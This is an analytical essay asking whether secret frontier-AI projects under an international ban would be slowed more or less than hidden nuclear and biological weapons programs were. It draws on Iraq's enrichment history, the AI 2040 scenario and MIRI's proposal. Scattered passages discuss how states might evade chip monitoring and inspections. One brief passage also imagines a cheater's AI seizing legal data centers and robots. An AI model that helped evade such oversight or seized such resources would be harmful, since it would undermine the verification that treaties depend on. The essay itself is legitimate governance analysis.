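# Where the analogy between covert weapons programs and covert AI development breaks down

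## What a secrecy penalty is, and what weapons programs paid

A covert weapons program is one that a state hides from the governments or inspectors who would act against it. Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa all ran covert nuclear programs between the 1970s and the 2000s, and the Soviet Union and Iraq ran covert biological ones. Covert AI development would mean secretly building a frontier AI system, one of the most capable in existence at the time. Some researchers and officials propose international limits on such systems, and the value of a limit depends partly on what a state could achieve by cheating in secret.

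No binding ban on frontier AI exists, and nobody has reported a hidden project to evade one. People therefore guess how such a project would fare from the record of hidden weapons programs, which were usually slow, small or expensive. They disagree about how that record applies to AI. AI runs on commercial chips, anyone with the file can copy the software, and much of the research is public. Some people conclude that secrecy would hinder an AI project less than it hindered a bomb program, others that it would hinder it more, and others that weapons history helps frame the question but doesn't provide an estimate.

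### Measuring the penalty

The secrecy penalty is how much slower, smaller or costlier a hidden program is than the same program run openly by the same state. The version in time is the easiest to work with:

P = T(hidden) / T(open)

A program that would take five years in the open but takes ten in secret has a secrecy penalty of 2. Both schedules have to be for the same state, because dividing Iraq's schedule by America's would mix the effect of secrecy with the gap in wealth and industry between the two countries. The budget also has to stay fixed, because a state can make up lost time by running several methods at once, and the penalty then appears as extra spending instead of delay.

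The delays come from four places:

- Getting inputs. A buyer who cannot name the purpose of an order goes through middlemen, accepts inferior goods, or picks a worse method because its parts are easier to buy.
- Building and running sites. Disguise costs money and time, and so does a spare plant in case someone finds the first.
- Learning. Staff cannot freely hire or consult outsiders, so they repeat mistakes that other people solved years ago.
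- Fear of exposure. Managers postpone or drop steps that might attract attention, whether or not anyone is watching.

If these delays add up to D years, the penalty is 1 + D / T(open). Only delays on the longest chain of steps count. A six-month wait for pumps adds no time if the building that will house them is a year late. A hidden program can also save time on some steps. The US National Academies, in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), observed that a state willing to accept more danger to its workers could assemble weapons in almost any large building.

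The secrecy penalty is often confused with the cheater's advantage, which compares the hidden project with rivals who obey the ban. Suppose a state could reach some goal openly in four years, but a penalty of 3 stretches that to twelve. If its rivals have stopped work entirely, it is still the only one to get there. If the ban lets equally able rivals continue at a third of their old speed, they all arrive together. When competitors start level, the hidden project gains ground if its pace, 1/P of the open pace for a penalty P, exceeds the pace the ban allows the others. A large penalty can therefore coexist with a large advantage. For example, even if Iraq had got a bomb ten years late, it would have been the only state on the Persian Gulf with one.

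### The risk of discovery

The chance of getting caught is a separate quantity, since a program can be quick and conspicuous or slow and safe. If the chance of exposure in any one year is d, the chance of finishing in T years unseen is (1 − d)^T. For a five-year program and a ten-year one, that gives:

| Yearly chance of exposure | Unseen after 5 years | Unseen after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
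| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

T in the formula is the time a program must stay hidden, so a secrecy penalty that lengthens the program also makes detection more likely. If the risk of detection is 20% a year, a penalty of 2 stretches a five-year program to ten years and cuts its chance of finishing undetected from about one in three to one in nine.

The formula uses the same d for every year, but real programs are easier to detect at some stages than at others. The National Academies judged that building and operating plants to make bomb material is the most detectable activity, while a house-sized building could hold enough finished material for hundreds of weapons. They also estimated that even an experienced state's hidden production program would involve several hundred people or more, any one of whom might talk. A better model would make d low during laboratory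 work, high during construction and production, and low again once the material is in storage.

### What each kind of program has to make

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share to around 90% for weapons. In the National Academies' worked example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yield 4 kilograms of 90% material and 996 kilograms of waste. A reactor converts part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body, considers 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium enough for a first weapon, and calls this amount a significant quantity. At the ratio above, 25 kilograms of enriched uranium takes about six tonnes of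 natural uranium. Experienced states can make more than one bomb from a significant quantity.

Plutonium production is harder to hide than uranium enrichment. A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and satellites can detect it with infrared sensors. A gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning cylinders, can look like an ordinary industrial building.

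A biological weapon is made from a living organism or a toxin that an organism produces. Its makers need a suitable strain, equipment to grow it in quantity, and a way to process it so that it survives storage and release. They can grow a large stock from a small sample, so they need nothing like the tonnes of ore that a nuclear program requires. The same equipment is used to make vaccines, medicines and food, and Iraq passed off its Al Hakam plant as an animal feed factory.

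Building a frontier AI model takes compute (processing power from large numbers of specialised chips in data centers), algorithms, data, and people who know how to combine them. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts its data well, and further training on particular tasks improves it. The weights are the finished product, and they fit in a file. Most comparisons with fissile material start with compute because it has the largest physical footprint of these inputs.

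### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's enrichment program is the best-documented case of a large hidden effort, because the UN gave inspectors unusually wide powers after the Gulf War and a high-level defection in 1995 brought to light half a million pages of documents. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) draws on those documents and on Albright's own part in the inspections.

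In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor that it believed Iraq would use to make plutonium. Later that year, Iraq's leaders decided to enrich uranium instead, in complete secrecy. Their main method was electromagnetic separation, which fires a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field that bends the lighter isotope more sharply than the heavier one. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. Iraqi planners knew that the method was expensive, wasted uranium and needed a lot of labour, but it was thoroughly documented in the open literature, and no international export control list covered its main equipment.

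Progress was slow. Iraqi scientists first separated uranium in January 1986. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings for a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which was to hold 90 separators and make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Only eight separators were running when the war stopped work in January 1991. In their best month, November 1990, they worked at about 5% of their design output. By the time work stopped, the whole electromagnetic program had produced about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and virtually no highly enriched uranium. Based on the average enrichment Iraq declared, the low-enriched uranium contained roughly 70 grams of uranium-235, about half a percent of the amount needed for the first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

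The cost is harder to establish. Albright put the enrichment work, which covered at least five methods, at more than $1 billion. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimated that the whole nuclear program cost perhaps $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that Tarmiya alone cost $2–3 billion. These totals cover different things, but a cost penalty calculated from Iraq would still be uncertain by a factor of several, even before choosing a baseline.

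All four kinds of delay appear in the record. The clearest evidence of delay in getting inputs is a September 1987 planning study described by Albright. It estimated that Tarmiya would need about 40 months to make its first 15 kilograms from natural uranium, and about 24 if it started from 1.7 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium. Iraq had bought almost exactly that much from Italy, but the stock was under IAEA safeguards and Iraq never diverted it. It looked abroad for uranium outside safeguards and, by its own account, found none. An open program could have used the Italian stock, so on paper this obstacle added about 16 months.

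Secrecy also added work at the sites. Builders buried Tarmiya's power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. Iraq also built a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, using only Iraqi labour, so that one might survive if an enemy found the other. The twin was 80–90% complete in January 1991 but had received no separators, partly because Iraq could not train staff for two sites at once. The centrifuge team made steady progress from 1988 to 1990, while German experts were helping it. The electromagnetic team had the old American papers, but its ion sources were persistently unreliable.

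Iraqi officials told inspectors that they decided against gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, partly because buying the supplies would attract foreign attention, according to Davis and Kay. Albright attributes the decision to poor progress, and reports a former Iraqi official's story that the team's leader had boasted of laboratory results he could not produce. The two accounts may both be true, but the officials' version should be treated with some skepticism, because managers of a failing project have a motive to blame the need for secrecy.

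The same problem affects the whole Iraqi case. Machines broke down, senior scientists feuded, and according to the same former official, the program made a few grams of highly enriched uranium in 1989 mainly to quiet its critics. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes failures like these to weak states under personal dictators, which lack the institutions to manage a project of this size. An open Iraqi program would have had the same dictator and feuds.

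By three estimates, Iraq was still heading for a late success when a war it had started for other reasons exposed its program. Albright thought the first 15 kilograms could not have come before 1992 with enriched feed or mid-1993 without it, and would probably have come at least a year or two later. Davis and Kay, writing earlier and more impressed by the engineering, put Iraq 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* likewise projected a small arsenal by the mid-1990s had Iraq not invaded Kuwait.

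### States that hid

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorts the states that have pursued nuclear weapons by strategy. Sprinters race for the bomb and do not fear interference, sheltered pursuers build under the protection of a great power that finds them useful, and hiders build in secret. Hedgers deliberately stop short of building one. Of the ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, including Iraq, only South Africa succeeded, according to a review by Switzer (2024), also titled *Seeking The Bomb*.

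MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article on Narang's research, reports that nineteen states tried to build bombs and ten succeeded. If the two counts use the same list, the nine that sprinted or had shelter all succeeded, and every state that failed was a hider. We can't attribute the whole difference to secrecy, because states hide when they are weak enough for others to stop them, and Switzer notes that sprinting is open only to major powers. A strong state that chose to hide might do much better than one in ten.

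The count allows a rough check on the discovery formula. If a typical hidden effort lasted ten years, one success in ten implies a yearly chance of failure of about 21%, close to the bottom row of the table. That number includes everything that can end a program, and only some of that is discovery in the formula's sense. Israeli jets destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, when it was within weeks of completion by Narang's estimate in the MIT article. Libya gave up its program under American and British pressure, and Iraq provoked a war.

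The value of d also depends on what counts as discovery. The National Academies reviewed American intelligence on foreign nuclear programs and found that in every known case, including South Africa's, the United States learned of the effort relatively early, well before a finished device. Washington cut off nuclear cooperation with South Africa in 1976, and a Soviet satellite spotted an apparent test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, before South Africa built its six bombs in the 1980s. Secrecy protected the details of the program, and nobody acted forcefully enough on the suspicion to stop it. Pakistan also got its bomb even though Washington knew of the effort from the mid-1970s. If discovery means that some foreign agency suspects a program, d is very high, but if it means that someone ends the program, d is a good deal lower and depends on politics as much as on intelligence.

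"In every known case" is weaker than it sounds, because a program that nobody noticed cannot be a known case. The claim is generous even for Iraq. Davis and Kay call the prewar failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error. Analysts had thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Its importance became clear after an American plane diverted from another mission hit the main building and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hauling out equipment.

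Narang's categories also need some caution. He reports that his model, which predicts a state's strategy from its security and politics, gets over 85% of the historical cases right, but Switzer finds parts of its logic circular and calls it a heuristic. The larger limitation for the secrecy penalty is that a count of successes and failures doesn't measure how much faster hiders would have gone in the open, only that they usually failed.

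### The missing denominator

Calculating that ratio requires a value for T(open), which hardly any weapons program provides. Narang told MIT that only America and the Soviet Union ever ran an all-out race like the Manhattan Project. Both of those programs were secret, as was China's. Sprinters had less to fear from exposure than Iraq did, but they still didn't work in public, and none of them ran the same program again in the open.

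The closest baseline for Iraq is the Manhattan Project, which used the same electromagnetic method and produced a bomb from scratch in about three years. Iraq made its formal decision in late 1981 and, by Albright's estimate, would probably have had its first 15 kilograms between 1993 and 1995, eleven to fourteen years later. The ratio of about 4 is best treated as a rough ceiling on the penalty, since an open Iraqi program would surely have taken longer than the American one. The true penalty could be anywhere from a little over 1 to about 4, and the Iraqi documents do not narrow that range much.

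The known cases are also a biased sample. Programs that nobody ever found are missing, and Shaw (2022), in another review of *Seeking the Bomb*, points out that Narang's list excludes states that never seriously considered a bomb. Wartime secrecy is a different burden from hiding from inspectors, because the Manhattan Project could commandeer land, factories and physicists, and no foreign inspector had any right to enter.

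AI has a much better baseline. Companies sell access to frontier models and let outsiders test many of them, so anyone can look up roughly when a public model first reached a given level of performance. An analyst who knew what a covert project had achieved could compare it with those dates, which no one could do for Iraq. The baseline is incomplete because companies keep their training methods private and don't release some models. Also, for a state with no leading AI company of its own, the commercial frontier reflects what other countries did openly, which is a different denominator from the one in the definition.

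## The case that covert AI would pay a larger penalty than weapons programs did

Secrecy probably slowed Iraq's enrichment program by no more than a factor of about four. Some researchers who study limits on AI expect it to slow an AI project much more. The most detailed case is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The deal makes sense only if neither side could win by cheating, so the team modelled a hidden Chinese project and concluded that it would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

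The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has proposed a stricter agreement that would halt work on superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The team also expects hidden projects to struggle.

Neither group wrote its case as a comparison with weapons programs. Put next to the weapons record, the case runs like this:

1. Progress in AI depends on compute. Better models come partly from larger training runs, and researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work.
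2. A hidden project could hold only a tiny share of the world's compute, because most AI chips sit in data centers that are too big to hide.
3. The project could not easily get more, because AI chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium does.
4. A bomb needs a fixed amount of material, whatever other countries own. The advantage from AI is relative, so a project that trails the public frontier gains little even if it keeps improving.

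The claim about relative advantage is really about the cheater's advantage and not the secrecy penalty.

### How much compute a cheater could hide

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors would use chip companies' sales records to find existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, which the other side could audit. They would also watch the few factories that make new chips. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

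The AI Futures team then estimated how much compute China would obtain without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. Their 80% interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

In reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project gave the numbers behind the story. Its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents (units of compute equal to one Nvidia H100 chip), and the whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Other figures for the hidden share also appear in discussions of the plan. Here they are on the same scale:

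| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median quoted in discussion | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Untraced chips according to Astral Codex Ten | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 1.5 million comes from a commenter on a follow-up post by the team, who cited it as the team's median estimate. The team replied that this number is "before accounting for detection". So 1.5 million is roughly what China might divert if nobody caught it, while 500,000 is what the hidden project has in the team's story. The commenter found this confusing, because the 80% interval already describes what China could take without leaving unambiguous evidence. Presumably weaker evidence could still lead to discovery, but the team didn't say how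 much of the threefold gap comes from that. Treating 500,000 as the team's central estimate of what China could take may understate that estimate by a factor of three.

### From a small share to a long delay

Another reader, working from the scenario's dates, asked why the hidden project would need "10+ years to do 1 year of work". The pause takes hold in 2030, and in an alternative branch where everyone races, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader interpreted the scenario as having the hidden project reach superintelligence around 2044.

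The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so even if the hidden project used all its chips for research, it would be outnumbered 200 to 1. That ratio is for all companies combined, so any single company would have a smaller lead. But the plan requires companies to publish their methods, so they would partly work as one project. The hidden project could read the same publications, which is one reason nobody expects it to be 200 times slower. The team acknowledged that the answer depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks.

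Taken at face value, these dates give a penalty of 14, more than three times the ceiling for Iraq, since the hidden project takes fourteen years to do what the racers do in one. But American companies lead the race in the 2031 branch, so the ratio compares a hidden Chinese project with American companies. If China needed three years to do the same work in the open, the penalty would be a little under 5, not much above the Iraqi ceiling. The delays in years are also similar. Iraq was heading for a bomb eight to eleven years later than it would have had one at the Manhattan Project's pace, and the hidden AI project would be eleven to thirteen years late.

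The case for a larger penalty is stronger if we measure size instead of time. Suppose China openly held a tenth of the world's compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents. A hidden project with 500,000 would have a fortieth as much. Iraq's program already employed thousands of scientists, and an open version is unlikely to have been 40 times larger.

The plan's timetable also depends on the estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors calculated that a cheater would need "somewhere north of a decade", and they wanted the deal to give the parties what they need before then. In the scenario, governments hand their most dangerous decisions to trustworthy AIs in 2040, about four years before the hidden project would succeed. If the hidden project moved 40% faster than the reader's dates imply, it would also finish in 2040.

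### When a small hidden project is worth having

A state's first bomb gives it something other states have to take into account, even if another country has thousands. A secret AI model is worth much less if it only does what any government can already buy.

This is why the AI Futures plan slows algorithmic progress but lets the world's supply of compute grow. The public frontier keeps advancing, so a hidden project has more to catch up with. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't give a state much of an advantage under that plan, but might under a complete shutdown. He imagined a world in 2040 where talks about restarting AI have dragged on for years, while a hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. He didn't think it was obvious which plan would handle cheating better.

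Whether AI advantage is relative in the sense that matters here depends on the treaty. If everyone else has stopped, a hidden project only needs to reach some dangerous level of capability before anyone finds it, and its position looks much like Iraq's.

One participant in the same discussion, who wanted governments to dismantle the advanced chip industry, disagreed. He argued that a cheater with a smarter AI would be more dangerous under the AI Futures plan, because it could seize a few percent of the huge legal data centers and put an existing robot economy to work. Without those, it would have to build its own factories and drones, and other countries would notice. So a treaty that lets the frontier advance would shrink a hidden model's advantage over legal models but leave it more computing power and robots to use.

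### MIRI's guess

MIRI's proposed agreement would bring most AI chips under monitoring, let people keep running today's models, and ban research that makes AI more capable. Responding to the objection that China would cheat, a member of the team wrote that "Nobody knows" how many chips would escape monitoring, but guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Some would be chips that a state hid before the agreement. Others could come from buying gaming hardware in bulk and modifying it, though the team member thought inspectors would probably notice.

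The top of MIRI's range, 500,000 chips, matches the size of the hidden project in the AI Futures scenario, but it would be a larger share of the world's chips. MIRI wants an agreement soon, when the world will have far fewer chips than the 200 million in the scenario. If the total were 20 million, 500,000 would be 2.5% of it, well above the AI Futures interval. Kokotajlo's figure of 100,000 also falls inside MIRI's range, and he thought that many chips might matter under the kind of halt MIRI is proposing.

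MIRI expects the number of hidden chips to fall over time as they burn out and inspectors find more of them. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thought chips mostly break after about five years of use, and MIRI's author knew of no good estimates. Another participant suggested that hidden stocks would also shrink because staff change their minds and talk, and owners are tempted to sell their chips to buy-back programs.

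Chip failure matters a lot for a project that needs more than a decade. If 10% of the chips fail each year and the project can't replace them, about a third are left after ten years, and at 20% a year, only a tenth. The project would have the least compute at the end, when it is trying to train its most capable model. Weapons programs didn't have this problem with their main material, since enriched uranium stays usable for far longer than any program lasts. This seems one of the better arguments for a larger penalty for AI, but it needs data on chip failure that neither group had.

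MIRI's optimism also assumes that governments will accept very intrusive inspections, and threaten force against anyone who refuses, once leaders believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Less frightened governments would presumably accept only weaker inspections, which would miss more chips.

### Doubts about the estimates

The AI Futures team says that many of its members had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. They list the subject as one where further work could easily improve the analysis. Their scenario assumes that governments act in time, and they say covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts late, when AI systems are already speeding up AI research.

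MIRI reported evidence against its own position. Early work on recent AI innovations found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took fewer than 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in roughly a week. By that measure, chip controls would block only about a third of such innovations. MIRI replied that many ideas still need testing at large scale, and proposed that anyone training a model with more than 10^22 operations on monitored chips should have to show inspectors the code. This would stop a cheater from using legal data centers for its tests, but it wouldn't stop tests on hidden chips.

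Some critics think even a tiny share of the world's compute could be enough for a covert project. The commenter who cited the 1.5 million median compared it with the human brain. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and an H100 performs one to four times that many. The hidden chips could then match 1.5 to 6 million brains, if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. The AI Futures team answered that algorithms spread to hidden projects while chips don't, which is why their plan expands compute and holds back algorithmic progress. The commenter asked what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. The answer has to be that the project would lack the chips or the people to do it quickly.

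The scenario includes a version of this problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay about how the agreement would make decisions, quotes a passage in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. People in the story worry that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project, and the American and Chinese presidents argue and eventually agree to ban it. The essay objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes apart from bargaining and threats. The ban would also come after the research was public, so it would bind the companies but not stop a covert project from using the results.

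Other critics think the team worries too much about cheating. The participant who wanted to dismantle the chip industry put the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project at over 70%, and doubted that either government would try one if it was genuinely afraid of AI. Over a fourteen-year project, a 70% chance would mean a yearly risk of exposure of about 8%, well below the 21% yearly chance of failure from all causes that the record of hidden nuclear programs implied.

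## The case that covert AI would pay a smaller penalty

The estimates so far assume that a frontier project needs a great many chips. People who expect secrecy to cost an AI project less than it cost a bomb program doubt that this will stay true, or doubt that governments could keep chips, models and methods away from a state that wanted them. Their reasons come down to four premises:

1. Companies sell AI chips by the million for ordinary business, so a state can buy them without inventing a purpose.
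2. A finished model is a file, and anyone who gets the file has the product.
3. Researchers publish much of the method.
4. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs.

The people who hold these views were mostly arguing about whether nuclear-style controls suit AI, or about how suddenly very capable AI will arrive, not about covert projects. A smaller secrecy penalty is an inference from what they wrote.

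### Chips, files and published methods

The first three premises appear in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A nuclear program needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. They write that AI has "no equivalent excludable input". Compute comes closest, because one Taiwanese company dominates the production of advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But Horowitz and Kahn expect China to catch up eventually, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that smugglers already evade controls.

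They deal with the other two premises more briefly. Trained models are "software, not hardware", and companies make money by spreading them. Technical knowledge "can be copied and shared indefinitely".

The smuggling reports show that a state can get some forbidden chips, but not that it can get as many as the hidden project has in the *AI 2040* scenario. Horowitz and Kahn also suggest that open models a little behind the frontier may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. If so, a state that wants AI for logistics or drones can download it and has no reason to run a covert project, so the penalty matters only to a state that wants something better than the open models.

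One of Horowitz and Kahn's arguments supports the opposite case, that covert AI would face a larger penalty. Like the AI Futures Project, they think the value of AI depends on how well it performs, while even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, though they call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept".

### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

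Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI internationally. Horowitz and Kahn think the model would fail. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which gives some countries access to nuclear energy and shuts out those that want weapons. A cartel needs to control something that nobody can get without its members, and they don't think AI depends on anything like that. They would rather govern AI through standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

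Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe object to the inspections themselves. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and because it runs through so much of the economy and the armed forces that an inspector would see far more than a treaty covers. A foreign government learns little about a country's conventional forces by visiting a nuclear power station there, but checking an AI model could require the country to hand over its algorithms, its training data and its plans for using the model. They therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed".

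The editors of the collection report that its contributors "broadly agree" that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Horowitz was one of the editors, and Vaynman and Volpe cite his article with Kahn, so the two publications aren't independent. The agreement has limits, since Miles Brundage, another contributor, calls for baseline standards and verification.

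These objections affect the secrecy penalty indirectly. If governments reject inspections as too revealing, a cheater faces less scrutiny. Its managers can order equipment openly, do without a decoy site and worry less about exposure. But if the objections ruled out a treaty altogether, the project would have no inspectors to evade.

The objection is also weaker against a treaty that covers AI regardless of its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe worry about the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, but an inspector enforcing a cap on all large training runs doesn't need to know who ordered a run, and can learn a lot from chip sales records and visits to data centers. The *AI 2040* plan would also require companies to publish their methods, which would leave inspectors fewer algorithms to steal. Governments that won't accept publication would still worry that inspections could expose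 their methods.

### Biological weapons as the precedent

If the four premises hold, covert AI looks more like a biological weapons program than a nuclear one. Vaynman and Volpe come close to this view without stating it. They name biotechnology and cyber capabilities as fields where military work is already hard to tell from civilian work. They write that someone could use an AI model built for drug discovery to design pathogens "with no outward signs of militarization at the laboratory".

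An AI project can copy a model from a file much as a biological program grows its stock from a sample, and it could use ordinary business as cover, as Iraq did for Al Hakam. The Soviet Union secretly continued a biological weapons program for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

Four kinds of delay slowed Iraq's enrichment program, and a covert AI project that used ordinary civilian equipment would reduce two of them, the delays in getting inputs and in running sites. It would avoid most of the trouble Iraq had with safeguarded uranium and disguised plants, although its staff would still work in isolation and its managers would still fear exposure.

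Suppose a program takes five years in the open and secrecy adds five more, three of them from inputs and sites. Removing those three years lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.4. With a 10% yearly risk of exposure, it also raises the chance of finishing undetected from 35% to 48%. If the civilian cover halves the yearly risk to 5%, the chance rises to 70%.

A civilian front could also shorten the time a project must stay hidden. Vaynman and Volpe think converting some civilian AI systems to military use could take hours instead of months. A company could then do years of legal work in public and hide only the last step. Under a ban on frontier AI, this would work only up to the treaty's limit, and the hard part is the work beyond it.

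The comparison with biology currently fails on size. Companies train frontier models in data centers too big to hide, while a biological program can fit inside a factory. Biology would be the better guide only if the fourth premise were true in a strong form, so that a frontier project no longer needed such buildings.

### Far better algorithms on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, holds the strongest form of that premise. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never reach superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a very different learning algorithm that needs much less compute. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system, simple enough for a small genome to specify, that nevertheless let people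 invent farming, science and computers.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need about "one consumer gaming GPU" (a graphics chip for home computers), even for training. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it is known. Knowing where the giant data centers are and what code they run would be "only marginally helpful" to governments. He also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take little research, perhaps 0–30 person-years. Thirty people could do that in a year, whereas the National Academies thought that even an experienced state's hidden nuclear program would need several hundred people.

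By one rough calculation, a covert project would need so little hardware that there would be little to find. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC could run human-level AI, and took 10^14 operations a second as an upper bound on what it would need. Twenty years of learning at that rate comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about six weeks. The AI Futures Project's hidden project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, could do 30,000 such training runs at once. At that scale, a shortage of chips would add almost nothing to the penalty, and the rest would come from the difficulty of finding the algorithm.

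Most of this rests on Byrnes's reading of neuroscience, and he says he is guessing. His 2023 post also mentions a forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, that put the compute needed orders of magnitude higher. A commenter on the post argued that the brain uses large circuits that are mostly inactive at any moment, while a language model uses all its parameters all the time and so does more computation for the same job. Byrnes replied that several prominent researchers would dispute that the two are doing the same job.

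Some critics accept that the brain proves better algorithms are possible but see no reason to expect one soon, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades without finding it. Others note that several newer language model designs match the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests to them that most progress comes from scale. The first systems to reach human level may also need the world's largest data centers, with versions that need fewer chips arriving later. If so, a hidden project would face a heavy chip penalty at the start, when being first matters most.

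The fourth premise can also be held in a milder form. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticises a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. It argues that chips, compute and data centers are unreliable signs of a rival's progress, because new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. Its example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost much less than American frontier models and surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The case shows how badly outsiders can misjudge even a company that isn't hiding, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy, because DeepSeek could publish, recruit and buy openly.

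One critic of the *AI 2040* plan quoted Byrnes in support of a proposal that governments restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States restricts research on nuclear weapons. He also suggested that American and Chinese officials be constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Daniel Kokotajlo saw some benefit in the restrictions but thought they would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

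### What cheap copies and cheap compute change

A covert project can copy a model only if someone has already built one worth copying, and it needs chips to run the copy. At best, a stolen copy gives a state the same model its developers have, and the developers will usually have far more chips to run it on.

Even then, copying does not necessarily lower the secrecy penalty, because it also speeds up the open program. Suppose a state could reach its goal openly in six years and secrecy adds four, so the secret program takes about 1.7 times as long. If a copied model saves three years on either route, the open program takes three years and the secret one seven. The state reaches its goal sooner, but the penalty rises to 2.3. Because copying halves the open program's time in this example, it lowers the penalty only if it also removes more than half of the delay caused by secrecy. It might do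 so, since much of the delay in weapons programs came from staff repeating mistakes that others had already solved, and a copied model with published methods could help staff avoid some of those mistakes.

Falling compute needs also help everyone, but here the penalty does drop. Suppose a goal takes 5 million H100-equivalents working for a year. A hidden project with 500,000 needs ten years for that, and the same state working openly with 20 million needs three months. Suppose each also needs a year for work that extra chips can't speed up. Better algorithms then change the picture as follows:

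| Compute needed | Hidden project | Open program | Secrecy penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 11 years | 1.25 years | 8.8 |
| 10 times less | 2 years | 1.03 years | 2.0 |
| 100 times less | 1.1 years | 1.00 year | 1.1 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Both projects benefit by the same factor, but the hidden one saves more time because only it was waiting for its chips.

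A smaller penalty still doesn't put the cheater ahead. If the better algorithms are public, rivals that are still improving their models have them too, along with more chips, and would use both to move further ahead.

### When rivals have stopped

The best answer to this is that a project hiding from a ban may have no working rivals, in which case it doesn't matter that better algorithms would have helped them more. The hidden project starts from the last models and papers its former rivals left behind, and even a very large penalty would not stop it from being first, as long as nobody found it in time.

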